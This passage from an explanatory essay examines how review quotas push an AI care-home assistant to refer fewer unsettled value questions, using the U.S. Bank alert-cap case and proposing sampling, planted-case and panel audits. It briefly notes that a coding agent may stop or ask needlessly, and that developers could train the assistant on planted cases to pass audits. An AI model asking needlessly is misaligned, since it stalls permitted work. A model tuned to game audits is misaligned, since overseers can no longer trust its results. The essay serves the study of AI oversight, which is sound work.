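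Training didn't reliably make the model apply a consistent standard either. Moon fine-tuned one model to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, the model then answered about 1% of questions. Adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 90%. If the care-home assistant behaved the same way, a manager who asked for shorter replies could accidentally stop most referrals.

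### How often agents stop to ask

Developers have published few figures on how often their systems ask people for help during ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the most detailed, covering late 2025 and early 2026. The company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

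Anthropic calls recognising and acting on uncertainty an important safety property, and says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It doesn't mention a target for how often Claude should ask.

The closest thing to a sign of a referral-rate target is a figure for Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents both changes as progress and argues that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. That reading is fair when success is also rising. But if a product team made fewer interventions a goal in itself, and counted answers to the agent's questions as interventions, it could meet the goal by training the agent to ask fewer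 questions.

A cap on questions would also mainly affect difficult work. If Cosmic's figure is right, a team that limited questions to 10% of turns on every kind of task would have to suppress about two in five questions on the most complex tasks. The limit would change nothing on the simplest tasks, where Claude asked less than half as often.

Anthropic also lists common reasons why Claude stopped. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% it needed test results or diagnostic information. Vague requests accounted for 13%, missing passwords or access for 12%, and requests for approval for 11%. None of these categories is a value question, although a choice between approaches could involve one. Claude classified the reasons itself, and the sessions were overwhelmingly about software. Claude Code's rate would be a poor norm for a care-home assistant, because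 it depends partly on how often programmers forget to supply a password.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given an AI system a mix of settled and unsettled value questions, held it to a referral rate, and checked which questions it answered itself. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) has one of the closer designs. In one of its scenarios, an agent has instructions not to intervene until a legal review is complete, but the evidence suggests that it must intervene at once to prevent a harmful spill. The agent must either act or wait for a person. However, each scenario contains only one decision, so there is no referral rate to hold constant.

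Some parts of the argument don't need such an experiment. Arithmetic alone shows that a quota moves the threshold. The papers on RouteLLM and ReDAct show that engineers set thresholds from budgets, though only for calls to a larger model. The studies of abstention show directly that rewards and wording change how often models decline factual questions.

Applying those studies to value questions assumes that a model treats a contested question much like a factual one with the same chance of a bad mark. None of the training studies described here tested this, and the results on kidneys and self-driving cars support different conclusions.

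The argument about what operators will do rests mostly on analogy with call centres, health care and content moderation. But the bank's agents had bonuses and the midwives had other patients waiting. A language model has neither, so a similar drift would have to come from the people who write its prompts, design its rewards and set its threshold. Nobody seems to have measured whether residents fare worse when an assistant answers a value question that a nurse would otherwise have decided.

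## How can drift be detected and limited?

An operator can check a system it already runs by drawing a below-threshold sample, a set of cases the system did not refer, and having people read them. U.S. Bank did this for about five years. The samples showed that its threshold was too high, and the bank responded by ending the sampling.

### A bank that capped its alerts

American banks have to watch for money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that enforces these rules. At a large bank, software raises an alert when an account looks unusual, and an investigator decides whether to file a report, so an alert works like a referral. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes how U.S. Bank matched the number of alerts to the size of its staff.

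The bank searched its transactions with 22 queries, each a rule for spotting a suspicious pattern, and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. A second tool gave accounts a monthly risk score and raised alerts on a fixed number of the highest scorers, so the quota set the threshold. According to the *Complaint* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018), the software's vendor had recommended this. While the bank grew, it cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. For much of the period it had 25 to 30 investigators. One employee noted that the number of query alerts the bank worked on depended increasingly on staffing alone, and called this "a risk item".

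From 2007, staff also investigated samples of cases from just below the limits. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the previous year, an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way had led to a suspicious-activity report. The complaint gives a range of 30% to 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept most of the caps on its queries until 2014.

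The bank later reviewed old transactions, and FinCEN ties 1,528 late reports, on more than $318 million, to suppressed alerts. This is probably an undercount, because the reviews covered periods of about six months and the caps lasted at least five years. But the caps may not explain all of these reports. The review that produced 987 of them also widened what the queries searched for, and the other 541 concerned late 2015 and early 2016, after the bank had lifted most caps. The reports also record suspicions, which may be wrong.

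A consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept the scoring tool's monthly limit at 1,000 between April 2006 and December 2008, instead of reducing it to 500.

The penalties came to $613 million, according to the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp (2018). The Justice Department took $453 million, the bank's main regulator, the OCC (2018), took $75 million, and the Federal Reserve (2018) took $15 million. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but collected only $70 million, counting payments to other authorities towards the rest. The penalties also covered other failures, such as not reporting a customer who ran an illegal lending business, so the total doesn't show how much was for the caps alone. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000, saying that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

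### How many cases to sample, and from where

The bank's method is easy to apply to the care homes. Under the quota of 980, the assistant leaves 9,020 questions unreferred on each day of the worked example. Of these, 154 (1.7%) are unsettled on day one and 729 (8.1%) on day two, during the flu outbreak. A random sample of 200 unreferred questions would contain about 3 unsettled ones on day one and 16 on day two.

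The actual counts would vary by chance. If a share p of the unreferred questions is unsettled and the auditor draws n of them, the standard error of the estimated share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a sample of 200, this is 0.9 percentage points on day one and 1.9 on day two. In at least 19 samples out of 20, the auditor would find between 0 and 7 unsettled questions on day one and between 9 and 24 on day two. These ranges don't overlap, so one sample would normally be enough to show a change.

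An audit of 200 questions would give only a rough estimate of how many unsettled questions the assistant had missed. An auditor who found 3 could conclude only that the assistant had missed between about 30 and 390 that day. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

It is harder to tell whether the outbreak or the quota caused the increase. If the threshold had stayed at 1.5 on day two, 463 of 8,395 unreferred questions would have been unsettled, and a sample of 200 of them would have included about 11 unsettled ones. One sample isn't enough to distinguish 11 from 16 reliably. Over ten such days, the totals would be about 110 and 162, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

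Sampling just below the threshold works faster. If the score is reasonably accurate, the unreferred questions most likely to be unsettled are the ones that score just below the threshold. On day one, the 200 questions just below the threshold include about 22 unsettled ones. On day two they include about 60 if the threshold stays at 1.5, and 101 if the quota raises it to 1.97. One day's sample is enough to detect that difference.

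This sample also helps the operator decide whether to lower the threshold. If one miss is as bad as eight reviews, lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile whenever more than one in eight of the questions just below it are unsettled. On day one the share is 11%, so the threshold can stay the same. On day two, under the quota, the share is about 51%, so the threshold is far too high. Similarly, about 50% of the investigations just below U.S. Bank's limits produced a report, so the caps made sense only if the bank considered a report worth less than two investigations.

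But a near-threshold sample can't show how many cases the system misses overall. Applying 51% to all 9,020 unreferred questions would give about 4,600 misses, more than six times the true number. The same caution applies to the bank. Its review of old transactions produced 24,179 new alerts, which led to 2,121 reports, or about 9%, though the review also covered failures other than the caps.

Sampling near the threshold is also a poor way to find questions whose scores are badly wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier variation on day two, that 1,000 of the unsettled questions are of an unfamiliar kind and score no higher than settled ones. A random sample of 200 would then contain about 24 unsettled questions instead of 3, which would be an obvious warning. The 200 questions just under the threshold would contain about 41 instead of 22. The operator might respond by lowering the threshold slightly,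 but that would hardly help because half of the unfamiliar questions score below zero.

An operator can combine the two methods by giving every unreferred question some chance of selection and those near the threshold a higher one. It could draw 100 of the 200 nearest questions and 100 of the other 8,820. To estimate the total, it would count each sampled question from the first group as two and each from the second as about 88. The sample also gives the system some verdicts on cases below its threshold. Without them, it would have verdicts only on the cases it referred, which is known as the selective labels problem.

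Sampling unreferred cases cannot reveal cases that never entered the system. U.S. Bank's monitoring software did not cover Western Union transfers that non-customers made at its branches. TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume without automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Justice Department, as quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement.

FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the examination manual of a council of US federal regulators, describes a procedure that can find such gaps. Bank examiners choose customer accounts themselves, read two to three months of statements, and note anything unusual before checking whether the bank's system detected it. An auditor of the care homes could similarly visit a few homes, read the shift notes, ask staff which decisions troubled them, and look up what the assistant did with each.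 This is slow, but it would also identify the care worker who no longer asks the assistant about the widow's husband.

### Auditing without an answer key

An auditor who draws 200 questions still has to decide which ones are unsettled. Bank investigators face a milder form of this difficulty when they decide whether to file a report. The FFIEC calls that decision "an inherently subjective judgment", and banks don't have to confirm that a crime took place. But investigators apply a legal definition of suspicious activity, and no such definition exists for unsettled value questions.

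An auditor can give each question to several reviewers, who work separately and don't see the assistant's answer. Each writes down what the care worker should do and whether the question needed a person. They can also check whether the care plan already contains a decision, which is a matter of fact. The auditor records how the reviewers split, whereas Meta keeps only the majority view when it measures precision.

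A small panel will often miss disagreement. If opinion among care staff is split 55–45, three randomly chosen reviewers will all agree 26% of the time, and the question will look settled. If the split is 80–20, they will all agree 52% of the time. With five reviewers, these figures fall to 7% and 33%.

Reviewers' mistakes cause the opposite problem by making settled questions look unsettled. Suppose each reviewer misreads 5% of settled questions and gives a different answer from the others. At least one of three reviewers will then dissent on 14% of settled questions. The day-one sample has about 197 settled questions, so 28 would appear to divide the panel, while only 3 questions are truly unsettled. Even if reviewers misread 1%, mistakes would cause about 6 false splits, twice the number of unsettled questions.

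The panel therefore needs a second round, in which reviewers who disagree read each other's reasons. If one of them had overlooked a line in the care plan, the disagreement will probably disappear, but a dispute about lying to the widow will probably remain. The auditor should record both rounds, because people sometimes give way to a senior colleague without changing their minds.

Reading 200 questions three times each means 600 readings, more than half of what the nurses can review in a day. Deciding whether a question needed a person should take less time than answering it, but a weekly sample still seems more realistic than a daily one. Senior nurses who trained together may agree on a question that would divide residents' families, so some reviewers should come from outside the network.

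The other approach is to plant cases known to divide people. The operator could give a large and varied panel old questions, keep those that still split the panel, change the names and details, and submit them to the assistant. The share it refers gives a direct estimate of the miss rate. If planted cases score like other unsettled questions, the assistant would refer about 69 out of 100 on day one and 51 out of 100 under the day-two quota.

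| Audit | Day one | Day two, threshold kept at 1.5 | Day two, quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsettled questions in a random 200 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| Unsettled questions in the 200 just under the threshold | 22 | 60 | 101 |
| Planted cases referred, out of 100 | 69 | 69 | 51 |

Both the outbreak and the quota can change the results of the first two audits. The result for planted cases changes only when the threshold or the scoring changes, so the operator can use it to tell the two causes apart. The operator can run planted cases through a copy of the system without sending them to the nurses, so they take almost no review time once the panel has chosen them.

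Planted cases cover only disagreements somebody already knows about. A system could refer every planted question about lying and still miss a new dispute about, say, cameras in bedrooms. Planted cases also go out of date when a manager or a change in the rules settles the question. Even a large panel can misrepresent how divided people are, as the survey of Japanese care managers showed.

### What the safeguards cost

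The most direct safeguard against drift is a fixed standard with enough staff to meet it. On day two, meeting it would require 625 more reviews than the quota allows. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 104 hours, or thirteen eight-hour shifts. The network could employ the extra nurses all year, though they would often have little to do, or it could pay for an on-call rota and accept slower answers at the start of an outbreak. The network must still revise the standard when the score or the care homes change.

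The operator should then publish every change of threshold, with the reason and the expected effect. An entry might record that the threshold rose from 1.5 to 1.97 because the nurses could answer only 980 questions, and that the network expected about 267 more misses. FFIEC similarly asks banks to document and explain their thresholds, test them periodically, and generally get a senior officer's approval for changes. Keeping this log takes little effort, but it must also cover changes to prompts, since Moon's experiments showed that wording alone can change how often a model abstains. The log also relies on people giving honest reasons, and prosecutors say U.S. Bank's internal explanation for ending its tests was a pretext.

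When there aren't enough nurses, the assistant can mark a question "unsettled, not reviewed" and use a cautious default. In the widow's case, it could tell the care worker that no nurse is available, suggest comforting the widow without saying where her husband is, and leave a note for the morning. The record would show the shortage, and the worker would know that nobody had approved the suggestion.

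A cautious default is still a value judgement, and some questions have no cautious default. If a family wants to break the visiting rules to see a dying relative tonight, waiting until morning may amount to a refusal. The mark also creates evidence that the operator knew about its shortage, which some managers will want to avoid. For example, when U.S. Bank's new anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the chief compliance officer about the unmonitored transfers, his superior rebuked him for putting his concerns in an email.

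Reserving time for hard questions prevents easy ones from taking it all. The review desk with 600 minutes a day could set aside 240 of them, enough for four hard cases at 60 minutes each, and use the rest to check 120 easy ones. Without the reserve it could check 200 easy cases, so the reserve leaves 80 of them unchecked. If a hard case is worth ten easy ones, the desk's work with the reserve is worth 160 easy cases instead of 200, and the reserve is a mistake. If a hard case is worth forty, the work is worth 280. The operator also has to release unused minutes on days with few hard cases, and make sure staff don't get easy cases reviewed by labeling them hard.

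The U.S. Bank case also shows why whoever pays for reviews should not set the threshold. The bank's chief compliance officer oversaw the monitoring and also received the requests for more investigators. FinCEN says he chose to limit alerts to the number existing staff could review. But someone who doesn't pay for reviews has little reason to limit them, a problem that also came up with call centres. The network could let a clinical lead set the threshold while the finance director states what a review costs. If the director can't pay for the resulting referrals, the network would record a shortage and leave the threshold unchanged.

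Finally, the operator can use the referral rate as a reason to investigate, as the Nuffield Trust recommends for GP practices, without aiming for any particular rate. This works if the threshold is fixed, because the rise from 980 referrals to 1,605 on day two would prompt someone to look. Under a quota the rate can't move, so the operator has to watch the threshold instead. An operator that uses either signal still needs some regularly scheduled audits, because neither signal would reveal the 1,000 unfamiliar questions.

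### Can a cap be right when reviewers are overloaded?

Tired reviewers with long queues may make bad decisions, so an operator could reasonably argue that a cap protects the quality of reviews. In December 2009 U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer described the bank's staff as "stretched dangerously thin". An internal review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the bank had examined fewer than 100 of the more than 57,000 customers (possibly including some duplicates) whose activity had set off alerts. Lifting the caps without hiring anyone would mostly have added more unread alerts.

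Like the missed calls on the Adelaide wards, this is evidence that overloaded staff leave work undone. It doesn't show how much worse their decisions become, because nobody compared the investigators' accuracy on busy and quiet days.

Suppose the care homes' nurses review 980 questions on day two and handle 95% of the unsettled ones well, or 732 of 771. If they reviewed all 1,605 in the same hours, they would have 39% less time for each but would see 1,037 unsettled questions. Rushing would still be better if they handled more than 71% of those well. A network that found its nurses doing worse than that would be right to limit how many questions they review.

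But it can limit the nurses' work without raising the threshold, by rationing referrals openly as described earlier, so that the 625 questions the nurses can't reach are recorded as a shortage. FFIEC allows for this too. Its examiners check that alert volumes are not "tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels", and it accepts in its manual that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. The objection therefore justifies capping the queue, but not raising the threshold to hide the questions that don't fit.

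A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would treat long-term shortages more strictly. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), a bank that consistently failed to carry out its controls for lack of resources would have a material failure in its programme. The rule was still a proposal on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on it.

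### Audit results can become targets too

Goodhart's law applies to audits as well as referral rates: a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. If the network's board demands that no more than 4 of the 200 sampled questions be unsettled, a manager could meet this target by choosing a quiet day for the sample, replacing reviewers who often disagree, or excluding difficult conversations as "abandoned". The developers could also train the assistant on the planted cases.

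U.S. Bank reduced the validation of its monitoring software to paperwork. In 2008 the OCC found that the bank had not validated the software. In 2010 it found that the person who had since validated it was not independent, because he was responsible for the system. After that, the manager of the software wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, with the assurance that the colleague was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The manager also wrote that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

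The auditor should pick the day and draw the sample, and should replace planted cases regularly and keep them from the developers. Using several audits also helps, because a trick that improves the result of one often doesn't affect the others. For example, training on the planted cases won't necessarily reduce the number of unsettled questions in a random sample. The board should also avoid paying bonuses for audit results, since managers would have a reason to exaggerate misses if they were rewarded for finding them, or to look less carefully if they were rewarded for low numbers.

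An auditor can also check only whether the operator followed its own procedures, without judging individual cases. FFIEC tells examiners to focus on a bank's decision process. If the bank followed that process, they should not criticise it for failing to file a report unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The 2026 proposal is similarly meant to stop examiners and auditors from substituting their "subjective judgment" for a bank's reasonable, risk-based programme, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*.

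Such restraint is reasonable with value questions, since an auditor has no special authority to say what a care worker should tell the widow. But without answering that question, the auditor can still say that it should have gone to a person. An audit of procedures alone could find a complete threshold log, signed by the right officer, even though the network had left 729 unsettled questions to its assistant.

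### The operator can stop the audit

U.S. Bank's sample tests had already shown what was wrong, so better samples would not have helped. In 2009 the anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more investigations. The results thus put pressure on the bank to hire staff, and FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests to remove that pressure.

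Outside supervision took a long time to correct this. The OCC warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, but bank officials deliberately concealed the caps. According to the press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, one employee left references to limited resources out of the minutes of a meeting because he feared the OCC would object. In 2013 staff described the caps in a presentation for the chief executive, but the chief compliance officer removed the references. The bank did not hire outside lawyers to investigate until 2014, after questions from the OCC.

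A consultant then repeated the bank staff's work. Of 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits for queries, 26 (38%) showed unusual activity that the consultant could not reasonably explain. For the scoring tool, the figure was 21 of 97 (22%). The samples were small, and the consultant counted potentially useful alerts as well as clearly useful ones, but the results support the earlier tests.

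An audit is harder to stop if the people it might embarrass don't control it. The proposed 2026 rule would let a bank's employees test its programme, but generally not the anti-money-laundering officer or anyone who reports to that officer, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The 2018 complaint sought a court order requiring U.S. Bank to meet FinCEN once a year for two years to explain why its staffing was sufficient and what independent tests it had done. Without a reporting requirement like this, a regulator might not notice that a bank had stopped a voluntary test.

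Even large penalties may not deter banks. Most of the period in which TD Bank left transactions unmonitored came after the U.S. Bank settlement. FinCEN found that TD Bank had wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, and the Justice Department said the bank had postponed and cancelled necessary work to keep to a "flat cost paradigm". This one case can't show that penalties fail in general, because other banks may have removed their caps without anyone noticing.

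Banks at least have examiners with a legal right to see their records. A care-home network might have to create its own version, for instance by giving an outside auditor direct access to the logs under a multi-year contract that only a board vote could end early. The auditor would still depend on the network for payment and complete data. Publishing audit dates in advance would partly help, because families and staff could then see when an audit had been missed.
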